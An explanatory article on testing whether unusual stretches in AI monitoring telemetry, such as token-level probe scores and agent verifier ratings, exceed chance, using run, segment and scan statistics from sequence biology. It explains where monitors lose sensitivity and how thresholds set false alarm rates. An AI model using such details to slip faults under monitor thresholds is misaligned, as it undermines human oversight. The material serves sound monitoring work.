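# Testing whether unusual stretches in AI monitoring data exceed chance

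## What is being tested, and against what

Significance testing of AI monitoring data uses statistics to decide whether an unusual stretch in an AI system's records is more extreme than chance would produce. These records, called telemetry, are numbers that the system or its monitoring software produces during use, such as a score for each word of a conversation or a rating for each action of an automated assistant. Any record of a hundred thousand noisy numbers has a most suspicious passage, even if the system was doing nothing of interest, so finding one is not evidence by itself. The analyst has to compare it with the most suspicious passage that ordinary operation would produce. Biologists who search DNA and protein databases for matching stretches face the same problem and worked out much of the relevant mathematics.

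### Scores from probes and monitors

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers in its internal layers, and these lists are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to recognise one property of the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. Their linear probe takes the activations hᵢ of token i from a layer near the end of the model, weights them by a learned vector w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

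pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

The result is a numerical score for each token, with higher scores meaning more unusual. Obeso and colleagues shaded every token in a passage of legal writing according to its score. The phrase "at his residence in San Diego", which the model had made up, stands out in the shading even though the training labels concerned named entities, not circumstances of this kind.

A monitor is any system that watches the inputs, internal states or outputs of an AI system and flags some of them. A probe is a monitor that reads the model's activations. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway, and companies now use them on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe in the paper condenses the activations of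 all the tokens in a prompt into one number, and a number above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure. This work informed the probes Google runs in its public Gemini models.

Agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running code or calling a tool, produce a different kind of record. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers, models that rate the agent's progress after each action, typically between 0 and 1. A high rating means the task is going well, so an analyst looking for trouble would subtract it from 1. Agent records can also hold several numbers per step. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) attaches a set of uncertainty scores to each step, computed from the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. Other records are coarser. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents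 assigns each interaction a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion.

A run is an unbroken sequence of high scores in the record. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses runs in practice, flagging individual tokens and then joining neighbouring flagged tokens into a single span of suspect text. A segment is any contiguous part of the record, and may include some low scores. Segments are necessary because a real fault need not produce a high score on every token it covers. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong.

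### Nine highs in a row

Suppose a probe marks each token as "high" or not, and 20% of tokens are high in ordinary text. An analyst scrolling through a 100,000-token transcript finds nine highs in a row. Is that surprising?

The analyst needs a reference model, an explicit account of how scores arise when nothing of interest is happening. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis. The simplest one treats each token as an independent toss of a coin that lands "high" one time in five. Under this model, the probability that nine given tokens are all high is 0.2⁹, or about 5 in 10 million. This probability is a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the observed one.

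The arithmetic is right, but it gives only the chance of nine highs at one place fixed in advance, say tokens 40,001 to 40,009, which makes it a local p-value. The analyst instead chose the place because it looked striking. The relevant figure is therefore the global p-value, the chance of a result this extreme anywhere in everything the analyst searched. Nine consecutive tokens can begin at 99,992 places in the transcript, so the global p-value is at most 99,992 times 0.2⁹, or about 5%, which is about 100,000 times the local figure. The exact longest-run formula puts it slightly lower. Over a hundred ordinary transcripts, nine highs in a row would begin at about five places on average.

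Biologists use the same rule of thumb. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information explains in *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores* that a match with a p-value of 0.0001 in a single trial should be treated as having a p-value of about 0.1 if it was the best of 1,000 independent trials. The transcript example also involves multiple trials, which is easy to miss because the analyst computed only one probability for one run. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that choosing what to present based on the results is enough to cause the problem, even if nobody carries out many formal tests.

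The corresponding quantity for a monitor is the false alarm rate, the probability that an ordinary record or period of monitoring triggers an alarm. If the coin-tossing model held, a monitor that raises an alarm at any nine highs in a row would have a false alarm rate of at most about 5% per transcript. Sadhuka and colleagues define the rate for agents similarly, as the probability that the statistic crosses its threshold at any step of a successful attempt, however many steps the attempt takes.

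Repeated checks can push the false alarm rate very high. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors judged written chains of reasoning one step at a time, and a flag on any step counted as a flag on the whole chain. Fable 5 wrongly flagged 3.3% of sound chains, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged 82.2%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reports its monitors' detection rates at four limits on the false alarm rate, from 5% to 20%.

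### Four questions about one transcript

Testing the nine high scores means testing a stretch of data. An analyst could also test a single score, the whole record, or whether the process changed at some point, and the same transcript can look ordinary on one of these tests and extraordinary on another. *A review on outlier/anomaly detection in time series data* (Blázquez-García, Conde and colleagues, 2020) sorts unusual data by extent into single points, subsequences of consecutive points and entire series; a change in the process needs separate treatment.

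Checking whether a single score is unusual tells us little in the running example, because one token in five is high. The check becomes useful with graded scores, where a value of 0.999 might turn up once in a million tokens.

A stretch can be unusual even when every score in it is ordinary. *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2018) takes its main example from astronomy. A planet passing in front of its star dims it slightly, and even Jupiter would dim the Sun by only 1%. A planet crosses the star Kepler 1132 every 62.9 days. The star's brightness record contains one obvious outlier but no visible trace of the planet, so a search for unusual single measurements would find the outlier and miss the planet.

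A test of the whole record uses the total number of highs. The coin-tossing model predicts 20,000 highs in the transcript, with a standard deviation of about 126. A total of 20,600 is nearly five standard deviations too high, which chance would produce about once in a million transcripts, but those highs could be spread so evenly that no long run occurs. Conversely, the run of nine adds at most nine to the total, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Analysts sometimes choose between testing the whole record and testing its most extreme part without noticing, when they decide how to combine many token scores into one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scoring every token and averaging, which measures the whole record, while probe designs that take a maximum depend on the most extreme token or window.

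Now suppose that 19% of tokens are high in the first half of the transcript and 21% in the second. The total is 20,000, exactly as expected, but the halves differ by 1,000 high tokens, which is almost eight standard deviations if the analyst chose the midpoint as the boundary before looking. This is a lasting change, whereas an unusual stretch is a change that reverses. *anomaly* (2020), a paper on statistical software for finding such stretches, describes one as a change away from typical behaviour followed by a change back. Fisch and colleagues note that a temporary departure needs only one new set of parameters, because the old ones resume afterwards, while two unrelated changes need two. Using fewer parameters gives the test more statistical power. With agents, it is often more useful to look for a lasting change, because an agent that fails a task may have worked properly for most of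 it. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* accordingly marks a key failure step in each failed attempt.

Shuffling the 100,000 marks helps to distinguish these questions. The total would stay the same, but the shift between the halves would almost certainly disappear and the run of nine would probably break up. A method that gives the same result whatever the order of the marks therefore cannot test for runs or for change.

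### What a reference model must specify

Testing the most striking stretch requires a reference model with four specified parts. NCBI notes that "chance" can mean real but unrelated sequences, real sequences after shuffling, or sequences generated from a formula. The coin-tossing model generates sequences from a formula, which makes all four parts easy to see.

The test first needs the distribution of a single score, meaning how often a token scores high in ordinary text of the same kind. An analyst can easily measure this at the wrong token positions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports an experiment with a probe fitted at the last token of each text and then applied to every token. Activations in the middle of a text have their own averages and spread, so if 20% of final tokens score high, that rate may not hold elsewhere. The kind of input also matters. Kramár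 and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did not work well on long ones.

Multiplying 0.2 by itself nine times also assumes that a high score at one token does not make a high score at the next more likely. This independence assumption is probably the least safe of the four for AI telemetry. Obeso and colleagues gave every token inside a name or date the same label, which is one reason neighbouring scores might rise together. Sadhuka and colleagues state that verifier scores are generally not independent. Their verifier rates the whole history of the attempt after each action, so two consecutive ratings share almost all of their input.

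The amount of data searched depends on how many transcripts and analyses were tried, as well as on the length of each transcript. Someone who applies ten probes to a hundred transcripts and reports the best run has searched a thousand records, and trying several thresholds or model layers enlarges the search further.

The last thing to specify is the rule that picked the stretch, which is the hardest part to write down after the fact. If the analyst would also have reported nine highs out of ten, or a shorter run next to an alarming word, the test has to count those patterns too when they arise by chance under the reference model. Displays can hide such a rule. For example, the shaded legal passage in Obeso and colleagues leaves scores below 0.4 unmarked, which is sensible for reading but also draws attention to the brightest patches.

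The table starts from the coin-tossing model and changes one part at a time. Under the original model, a transcript has an average of 0.05 places where nine highs in a row begin.

| Part altered | Original assumption | New assumption | Expected number of qualifying places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of one score | 20% of tokens high | 25% of tokens high | 0.38 |
| Dependence | Each token independent | Still 20% high overall, but half of all highs are followed by another high | 78 |
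| Amount searched | One transcript | 100 transcripts | 5.1 |
| Selection rule | Nine highs in a row | At least nine highs among ten tokens | 0.42 |

Each part can be wrong while the other three are right. The dependence row is the most troubling, because an analyst who checked the share of high tokens against ordinary transcripts would find the expected 20% and might stop there. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all of its assumptions at once, including those about how the analyst selected the result, and that a very small p-value does not identify which assumption failed. A tiny p-value for a long run could mean that the model under study did something odd, or only that high tokens ordinarily come in clumps.

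Some critics take this as a reason to give up on such tests. *Statistical significance and its critics* quotes David Trafimow, co-editor of a journal that banned p-values, who argues that collecting evidence against a model already known to be wrong is pointless. The paper replies that a model need not be exactly correct, so long as the error probabilities it gives are close to the actual ones. This seems the right standard for telemetry. Tokens are not coin tosses, but a model that treats them that way is good enough if a monitor with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% raises false alarms on about 5% of ordinary transcripts. If highs clumped as in the dependence row, a monitor set to respond to nine consecutive highs would raise an alarm on practically all ordinary transcripts.

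## The longest run and the highest-scoring segment expected by chance

The global p-value of about 5% for nine highs in a row is slightly too high, because multiplying by the number of starting places counts a long run several times. For example, twelve highs in a row contain four places where nine in a row begin. Counting each run only once, at the token where it starts, corrects this. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, use this method to calculate how long the longest run of heads should be in a series of coin tosses, and their result applies directly to the marked transcript.

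### Counting separate runs

Let p be the probability that a token is high and n the number of tokens. A run of k or more highs starts at a given token if the token before it is low, which has probability 1 − p, and the next k tokens are all high, which has probability pᵏ. The expected number of separate runs of length k or more is therefore about

n(1 − p)pᵏ

The first token has no predecessor and needs a small correction, which makes no practical difference in a transcript of 100,000 tokens.

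To turn this expected count into a probability, the analyst can use the Poisson distribution. When many events each have a small chance of happening and hardly affect one another, the number that happen follows this distribution, and the probability that none happens is exp(−m) for an expected count of m. The longest run is shorter than k exactly when the transcript has no run of length k, so

P(longest run ≥ k) ≈ 1 − exp(−n(1 − p)pᵏ)

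With p = 0.2 and n = 100,000, the two formulas give these values:

| Length k | Expected separate runs of at least k | Chance that the longest run is at least k |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.12 | 99% |
| 7 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 19% |
| 9 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

About 95% of ordinary transcripts have a longest run of six, seven or eight. A run of nine is therefore only just unusual at the 5% level.

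The Poisson approximation would fail if the analyst counted every place where nine highs in a row begin, because those places come in clumps. When one place qualifies, the next also qualifies 20% of the time. The average clump therefore has 1/(1 − p) = 1.25 places, which is the ratio of the 0.051 expected places to the 0.041 expected runs.

The older way of justifying the Poisson approximation, described in *The Erdös-Rényi Law in Distribution, for Coin Tossing and Sequence Matching*, was tedious and required moments of arbitrarily large order (averages of ever higher powers of the count). The Chen-Stein method is much easier. *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations* (1989), by Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, presents Chen's discovery that the first two moments are often enough and also give an upper limit on the error. For 2,047 tosses of a fair coin, Arratia and colleagues put the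 chance of 14 or more heads in a row at 6.06%, correct to within 0.01 of a percentage point. For nine highs in the transcript, their bound on the error works out at less than one in a million, so any large error in the 4% figure would come from the coin-tossing model.

The longest run grows very slowly as the record gets longer. Setting the expected count equal to 1 and solving for k gives

k ≈ ln(n(1 − p)) / ln(1/p)

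which is 7.0 for the transcript. A transcript five times as long adds only one high, and a billion tokens would usually have a longest run of 12 or 13.

*On a New Law of Large Numbers* (Erdős and Rényi, 1970) proved a more general result about a player who wins or loses each of N fair games. It describes the player's highest average gain over any c × log₂N consecutive games. If c is below 1, at least one stretch of that length is practically certain to contain only wins once N is large. If c is above 1, the highest average approaches a fixed value below that of a perfect record, and over stretches that grow faster than log N it approaches zero. The longest winning streak is therefore about log₂N games. The question of the longest run came from a teaching experiment, according to a review of Erdös and Revesz (1975), *On a problem of T. Varga*.

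### Allowing gaps

A run ends at the first low token, so a run test misses faults that leave a few tokens unaffected. A passage with 14 high tokens and 4 low ones scattered among them may contain no run longer than three, which would not stand out because an ordinary transcript has about 640 separate runs of three or more.

One solution is to permit a fixed number of interruptions. Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986) describe earlier results on the longest run of heads containing up to a fixed number of tails. The analyst must still choose that number in advance, and every interruption counts the same, whether the token scored just under the cutoff or far below it.

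In *Methods for assessing the statistical significance of molecular sequence features*, Karlin and Altschul (1990) gave each letter of a sequence, such as each amino acid in a protein, a positive or negative score. They then looked for the segment with the largest total, called the maximal segment score, M. The segment may have any length, so there is no need to choose a fixed window. Their theory requires that at least one letter has a positive score and that the average score per letter is negative. For the transcript, the simplest choice is +1 for a high token and −1 for a low one, which gives an average of −0.6. The passage with 14 highs and 4 lows then scores 10.

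One of Karlin and Altschul's examples closely resembles the transcript. In a human keratin protein of 643 amino acids, 20.1% carry an electric charge. They scored the charged ones +2 and the others −1. The best segment has 25 charged amino acids among 54, for a total of 21, and a total that high would occur by chance less than 0.8% of the time. They also looked for clusters of the amino acid cysteine in the human protein thrombomodulin, scoring each cysteine +5 and everything else −1. The best segment has six cysteines in 24 positions, but a random sequence of the same composition would have a segment scoring at least as high about 91% of the time. Cysteine makes up 8.5% of this protein, so some clustering is normal.

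### Finding the segment in one pass

A transcript of 100,000 tokens has about five billion segments, but a program does not have to add up each one. It can read the tokens in order and keep a running total W, which starts at zero and changes with each score s:

W = max(0, W + s)

Grusea and Mercier (2018) give this recursion in *Improvements on the Distribution of Maximal Segmental Scores in a Markovian Sequence* and note that the highest value W reaches is the maximal segment score. This is because W always equals the highest total of any segment ending at the current token, or zero if every such total is negative. The best segment ending at the next token either extends the current best one or starts afresh, and starting afresh is better whenever the old total is negative.

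Here is the recursion applied to eleven tokens, with H for high and L for low:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | L | H | H | L | H | H | H | L | L | L | H |
| W | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

W peaks at 4 on token 7. It was last at zero on token 1, so the best segment runs from token 2 to token 7 and has five highs and one low. The program has to store only the current total, the position of the last zero and the best segment so far, which also makes the recursion practical as an alarm on a live system.

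### How high the score goes by chance

The next step is to find out how large M should be in ordinary text. Suppose the analyst starts adding up scores at some fixed token. The sum falls by 0.6 per token on average, so a high total is unlikely, and Karlin and Altschul's theory shows how quickly it becomes less likely as the total rises. The rate depends on a number λ, the decay rate, which is the positive solution of

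Σ pᵢ exp(λsᵢ) = 1

where pᵢ is the probability of score sᵢ in ordinary text. Zero always solves this equation too. As λ increases from zero, the left side first drops below 1 because the average score is negative, and later climbs without limit because at least one score is positive. It crosses 1 exactly once on the way up.

This value of λ makes the average of exp(λ × sum) equal to 1 after any number of tokens. The exponential behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. That gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. By the same reasoning, the probability that the sum ever reaches y is at most exp(−λy).

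For the transcript, the equation is 0.2 exp(λ) + 0.8 exp(−λ) = 1. Writing x for exp(λ) turns it into x² − 5x + 4 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 4. The positive root is λ = ln 4, or about 1.39, so each extra point of score makes a segment four times rarer.

A second constant, K, corrects for the overlap between neighbouring starting points, as the factor 1 − p does for runs. Karlin and Altschul give K as a rapidly converging series in general, but for the transcript it is easy to derive by following W. In ordinary text, W is at zero 75% of the time. A high token then lifts it to 1, so 0.75 × 0.2, or 15%, of tokens begin a new climb. By the standard gambler's ruin formula, the chance that W gets from 1 to y before it returns to zero is 3/(4ʸ − 1), which is very nearly 3 × 4⁻ʸ. The expected number of successful climbs per token is therefore 0.15 × 3 × 4⁻ʸ, or 0.45 × 4⁻ʸ, so K is 0.45. Karlin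 and Altschul's formula for this case, (q − p)²/q, where q is the probability of a low token, gives the same value.

Successful climbs are rare and almost independent of each other, so their number again follows a Poisson distribution:

P(M ≥ y) ≈ 1 − exp(−K n exp(−λy))

This shape is a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail towards high scores. M grows as (ln n)/λ, which is 8.3 for the transcript, and the constant K lowers the typical value to just under 8. Half of all ordinary transcripts score at least 8, 16% score at least 9 and 4% score at least 10. The passage with 14 highs and 4 lows is therefore about as surprising as nine highs in a row was under the run test. A monitor that reads a billion tokens, ten thousand times as many, needs a threshold of 17 to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, because ordinary text of that length would reach 16 about 10% of the time.

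Allowing gaps makes the test less sensitive to unbroken runs. Nine highs in a row has a global p-value of 4% under the run test. Under the segment test it scores 9, which has a p-value of 16% because many broken patterns also score 9 and count toward the p-value.

### Choosing the scores

The scores +1 and −1 were arbitrary, and an analyst could use other values to find other kinds of fault. A run test is the special case in which a low token scores minus infinity, so no segment containing one can have the highest score. The equation for λ then reduces to 0.2 exp(λ) = 1, which gives λ = ln 5, and K becomes 1 − p. With these values, Karlin and Altschul's formula becomes the run formula.

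Every set of scores has a kind of segment that it finds best. Karlin and Altschul proved that in the high-scoring segments of a long random sequence, the letter with score sᵢ appears with frequency

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(λsᵢ)

With scores of +1 and −1, chance segments have 0.2 × 4 = 80% highs, compared with 20% in the rest of the transcript. A chance segment that scores 10 is typically about 17 tokens long. The keratin scores of +2 and −1 imply that chance segments are about 49% charged, and the segment Karlin and Altschul found was 46% charged.

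This theorem leads to a rule for choosing scores. Suppose that real faults contain more of some letter than chance segments with the same total do. Raising the score of that letter would then lift the real faults above the chance segments, so the original scores could not have been the best ones. No such improvement is available once the two kinds of segment have the same composition. The best scores are therefore those whose implied frequencies qᵢ match the frequencies in real faults. Rearranging the formula gives

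sᵢ = ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)/λ

A letter's score is its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of its frequency in a fault divided by its frequency in ordinary text. Dividing the score by λ only changes the units, and λ is 1 for the plain logarithm.

Suppose one kind of fault raises the share of high tokens from 20% to 40%. A high token should then score ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 and a low one ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The table compares these scores with the two earlier sets of scores on a short, intense fault and a long, mild one. Each row uses a threshold that causes false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary transcripts.

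| Score for high / low | Share of highs it finds best | Threshold | Twelve highs in a row | 500 tokens, 40% of them high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −∞ (run test) | 100% | 9 | Detected | Detected about 7% of the time |
| +1 / −1 | 80% | 10 | Detected | Detected about 40% of the time |
| +0.69 / −0.29 | 40% | 14.5 | Missed, with a score of 8.3 | Detected more than 99% of the time |

The long fault contains about 100 more highs than normal, but scores of +1 and −1 miss it more than half the time because the running total keeps falling back to zero inside the fault. No single set of scores is best for both faults.

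The same method works for a probe that gives graded scores. The analyst can divide the scale into bands and treat each band as a letter. If values above 0.9 make up 1% of ordinary tokens and 10% of tokens in known faults, a value in that band should score ln 10, or 2.3. Estimating the fault frequencies requires examples of the fault, so for misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen, the analyst has to guess them. A poor guess makes faults harder to detect, but the p-value remains correct as long as the analyst fixed the scores before looking at the transcript, because it depends only on how the scores behave in ordinary text.

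### Averages at or above zero

AI telemetry can easily violate the requirement that the average score be negative. If the analyst adds up raw probe scores between 0 and 1, every token increases the total, and the highest-scoring segment is always the whole transcript. Karlin and Altschul suggest subtracting a constant somewhat larger than the average score. If the average probe score is 0.1 and the analyst subtracts 0.2 from each score, only segments that average more than twice the normal level have positive totals.

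How fast M grows with n depends on whether the average score is negative, zero or positive. If the average is negative, M grows with the logarithm of n. If it is exactly zero, M grows with the square root of n, and is typically around 400 in a transcript where half the tokens are high and the scores are +1 and −1. If the average is positive, M grows in proportion to n. With 60% of tokens high, the best segment would be nearly the entire transcript and would score about 20,000.

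False alarms become common well before the average score reaches zero. Suppose the analyst sets the alarm at a score of 10, assuming that 20% of tokens are high, but the true share in a new kind of document is 25%. Then λ falls from ln 4 to ln 3, K falls to 0.33, and the false alarm rate rises from 4% to 43%. At a share of 30%, nearly every ordinary transcript would set off the alarm. Because λ is in an exponent, small errors in the assumed share of high tokens matter far more than small errors in the length of the record.

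### Judging several moderate segments together

A transcript may contain several fairly high-scoring segments, none remarkable alone, and looking only at the highest ignores the evidence in the others.

The simplest test counts the segments above a chosen level. Karlin and Altschul showed that the number of separate segments scoring at least y is approximately Poisson with an expected count of K n exp(−λy). In the transcript, the expected number of segments scoring at least 9 is 0.17, so 16% of ordinary transcripts contain at least one such segment and 1.3% contain two or more. Karlin and Altschul applied this test to a fruit fly sodium channel protein. Its best segment had a p-value of about 3%, while the chance of finding three separate segments above a score of 7.6 was about 0.5%.

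Counting ignores how far each segment exceeds the level. Karlin and Altschul (1993), in *Applications and statistics for multiple high-scoring segments in molecular sequences*, therefore add the scores together. They first put each score S on a common scale:

S′ = λS − ln(Kn)

On this scale, a value near zero is typical of the best segment in a random sequence. If T is the sum of the r highest values, then for large x

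P(T ≥ x) ≈ exp(−x) xʳ⁻¹ / (r! (r − 1)!)

They tried this on a fruit fly protein that probably crosses the cell membrane twice. The two best segments had values of 4.4 and 2.5, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.08 when judged separately. Their sum, 6.9, had a p-value of 0.0035. Adding the third segment raised the p-value to 0.0053. Biologists had already proposed the two best segments as the membrane crossings.

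Combining segments helps most when the search is large. In a comparison of a chicken protein with a fowlpox virus protein, the three best matches had p-values between 0.0005 and 0.003. Karlin and Altschul point out that none of these alone would mean much in a database search with tens of thousands of comparisons, which generally requires a p-value near one in a million. Together, the three matches had a p-value of about 6 in 100 million, which is small enough.

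Choosing how many segments to combine can bias the result, because trying every number and reporting the lowest p-value is another search. In Karlin and Altschul's analysis of a human serotonin receptor, from a family of proteins that cross the cell membrane seven times, the p-value fell from 0.031 for the best segment to 0.00056 for the best six. They warn that their formula is inaccurate for more than two segments in a protein this short (421 amino acids). For telemetry, it would be safer to fix the number before looking at the data, perhaps at two or three.

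### Short records

All these formulas are approximations for long records. Karlin and Altschul consider 150 items long enough in practice for the maximal segment score. A transcript of 100,000 tokens far exceeds that, but an AI agent might finish a task in only 30 actions.

For a record of 30 actions, each with a 20% chance of a high rating, the long-record formula gives a p-value of 1.3% for a best segment that scores 5. The exact value is 1.1%, calculated by tracking the probability that W is at each height from 0 to 4, action by action, and adding up the probability that it reaches 5. The formula's value is slightly too high because it ignores the ends of the record. W starts at zero and takes time to climb, and a segment that begins near the last action has too few actions left to reach 5.

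A common correction is to subtract the typical length of a high-scoring segment from the length of the record. A segment scoring 5 is about eight actions long, so the corrected length is 22 and the p-value is just under 1.0%, which is now a little too low. For the full transcript, the correction removes only 17 of 100,000 tokens, so it makes no important difference.

An exact calculation is best for short records when the scores take only a few values, but it becomes harder with more complicated models. Grusea and Mercier study sequences in which each item depends on the one before it. They report that an existing exact method takes too long for sequences of more than about a thousand items, and they derive an approximation that accounts more fully for sequence length than the standard limiting formula does.

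### Fitting λ and K to data

An analyst can derive λ and K only if the model is simple enough to solve. Otherwise, the analyst can keep the Gumbel formula and estimate its two constants from records believed to be ordinary. *GNAT* (Pial and Skiena, 2023) did this for a tool that finds matching passages in two books, such as different translations of one novel.

GNAT can compare paragraphs with SBERT, a language model that converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. GNAT then rescales each pair's similarity to a score between −1 and +1. Only pairs more than three standard deviations above the average for unrelated paragraphs get a positive score, which keeps the average score negative, as the theory requires. The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which extends the recursion for W to two sequences, then finds the best-matching passages. It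 can skip paragraphs in either book because a retelling often leaves things out, but each skip lowers the score.

Skipping makes the constants impossible to derive. Karlin and Altschul's theory covers the comparison of two sequences, with the product of their lengths in place of n, but only if the matching segments have no gaps. No comparable theory exists for matches with gaps, although biologists have found in many empirical studies that those scores also follow an extreme-value distribution. To test whether the same holds for books, Pial and Skiena compared every pair among 1,000 unrelated books by different authors and recorded each pair's best score. They then fitted a Gumbel distribution to about 250,000 of these scores.

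The fitted curve follows the data closely. It peaks at 1.29 and has a scale (1/λ) of 0.30, so λ is about 3.3. Under this curve, a match between two books would need a score of roughly 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

The result is encouraging for AI telemetry because the scores come from a neural network and nobody assumed that neighbouring paragraphs are independent. The p-values still need some care. A thousand books form 499,500 pairs, but Pial and Skiena left out those with no match, apparently about half. The curve therefore describes only unrelated books with some match, and the p-value for any two unrelated books would be about half as large. Each book also appears in hundreds of pairs, so the 250,000 scores hold much less information than 250,000 independent comparisons would.

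Length is a bigger concern. Pial and Skiena simplified the fit by using the average length of a book for every pair. With λ at 3.3, doubling the length of one book should raise the typical best score by about 0.2, and doubling both should raise it by about 0.4, which is more than the scale of the distribution. Two very long novels could therefore look related just because there are more places for them to match. Fitting λ and K to the best scores of ordinary transcripts would raise the same problem, so the fit would need to include the length of each transcript.

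## Correcting for the number of places searched

The highest score expected by chance rises with the length of the record and with the number of window lengths, probes and transcripts in the search. The size of the correction depends on the number of independent chances for a false alarm, which is usually far smaller than the number of places searched.

### Windows of a fixed length

An analyst who expects a fault to last about 50 tokens can slide a 50-token window along the transcript, count the high tokens in each position of the window and keep the largest count, which is called a scan statistic. Like the maximal segment score, it allows low tokens inside the stretch, but the analyst fixes the length in advance.

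In ordinary text, a 50-token window contains 10 highs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A given window has about a 2 in a million chance of containing 25 or more. The transcript has 99,951 such windows, so an ordinary transcript of the same length would have 0.21 windows this extreme on average. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the local p-value by the number of tests, therefore gives a global p-value of 21%.

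The true figure is only about 5%. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 tokens, so when one window reaches 25 highs, the next few often do too. As with runs, the analyst should count clusters of qualifying windows instead of individual windows. For a window of w tokens and a threshold of b highs,

expected clusters ≈ n(b/w − p) × P(exactly b highs in w tokens)

The factor (b/w − p) reflects how quickly a cluster ends. If half the tokens in the window are high, the token that leaves at the next step is high 50% of the time and the token that enters is high 20% of the time, so the count falls by 0.3 per step on average. When b equals w, the formula becomes the one for runs. For 25 highs in 50 tokens, it gives 0.048 expected clusters, with just over four windows in each.

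If the local p-values are right, the Bonferroni correction never understates the global p-value, however the tests depend on one another. It raises the threshold only slightly for short windows, from 25 highs to 26, but much more for long ones. With 5,000-token windows, a threshold of 1,102 highs has a false alarm rate of about 5%, but an ordinary transcript contains about 18 qualifying windows on average, because these windows occur in clusters of several hundred. Bonferroni would therefore require about 1,140 highs.

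Exact formulas exist only in a few cases, as *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) notes, so the literature offers several other approximations. One by Dembo and Karlin treats the qualifying windows as separate events. *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with rates of convergence* (2014) notes that it fails when the threshold is a fixed fraction of the window length, because the qualifying windows clump together. *Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions* (2016) describes an accurate approximation by Joseph Naus. It starts with the probability Q₂ that a record two windows long stays below the threshold, and the probability Q₃ for a record three windows long. Each further window then multiplies the probability by about Q₃/Q₂. All these figures still depend on the reference model.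 In simulations, *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) found that correlation between neighbouring values changes the tail probabilities considerably.

### Searching every length

The analyst rarely knows how long a fault will last, so the obvious solution is to try every window length. Windows of different lengths can be compared by expressing each count as a number of standard deviations above its average. The table shows how many highs a window needs to be flagged if the analyst searches the transcript at only one length, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

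| Window length | Highs needed | Share of highs | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 5.3 |
| 500 | 139 | 28% | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 1,102 | 22% | 3.6 |

A single threshold for all window lengths has to be high enough to limit false alarms from the shortest windows. Nine highs in a row are 6.0 standard deviations above average, yet 4% of ordinary transcripts contain such a run, so the threshold must be at least about 6. That threshold would miss a 5,000-token passage with 1,130 highs, which is 4.6 standard deviations above average, even though a search at that length alone would easily find it.

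Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains the imbalance for scores that follow a standard normal distribution. A record of n scores contains about n/w non-overlapping windows of length w. The highest of n/w independent normal values is usually close to √(2 ln(n/w)), and including the overlapping windows hardly changes this. For 100,000 scores, the highest value is therefore about 4.8 for single scores and 2.4 for windows of 5,000. As a result, the shortest windows determine the overall maximum. Naus and Wallenstein (2004) observed that such a search finds short signals at the expense of longer ones.

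Overlap also makes the Bonferroni correction too strict here. Correcting for all five billion segments in a record of n = 100,000 scores would require a threshold above 6.5 standard deviations. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) gives the required threshold as 5.21. It cites a proof by Siegmund and Venkatraman that, to a first approximation, the maximum over all segments behaves like the maximum of only n independent values.

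Dümbgen and Spokoiny proposed a remedy in 2001. They subtract a penalty from each window's score before taking the maximum:

√(2 ln(en/w))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. Short windows get a larger penalty because there are more of them. This makes scores roughly comparable across lengths, so long, mild signals are easier to detect. Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo showed in 2005 that the search with a single threshold reliably finds a signal in a long record if the signal's standardised size exceeds about √(2 ln n). With the penalty, √(2 ln(n/w)) is enough. For a fault of 316 tokens in a transcript of 100,000, the penalty reduces the rise in average score needed for detection by about 30%. In theory, when the record is very long, an analyst who doesn't know the fault's length can detect it almost as well as one who does.

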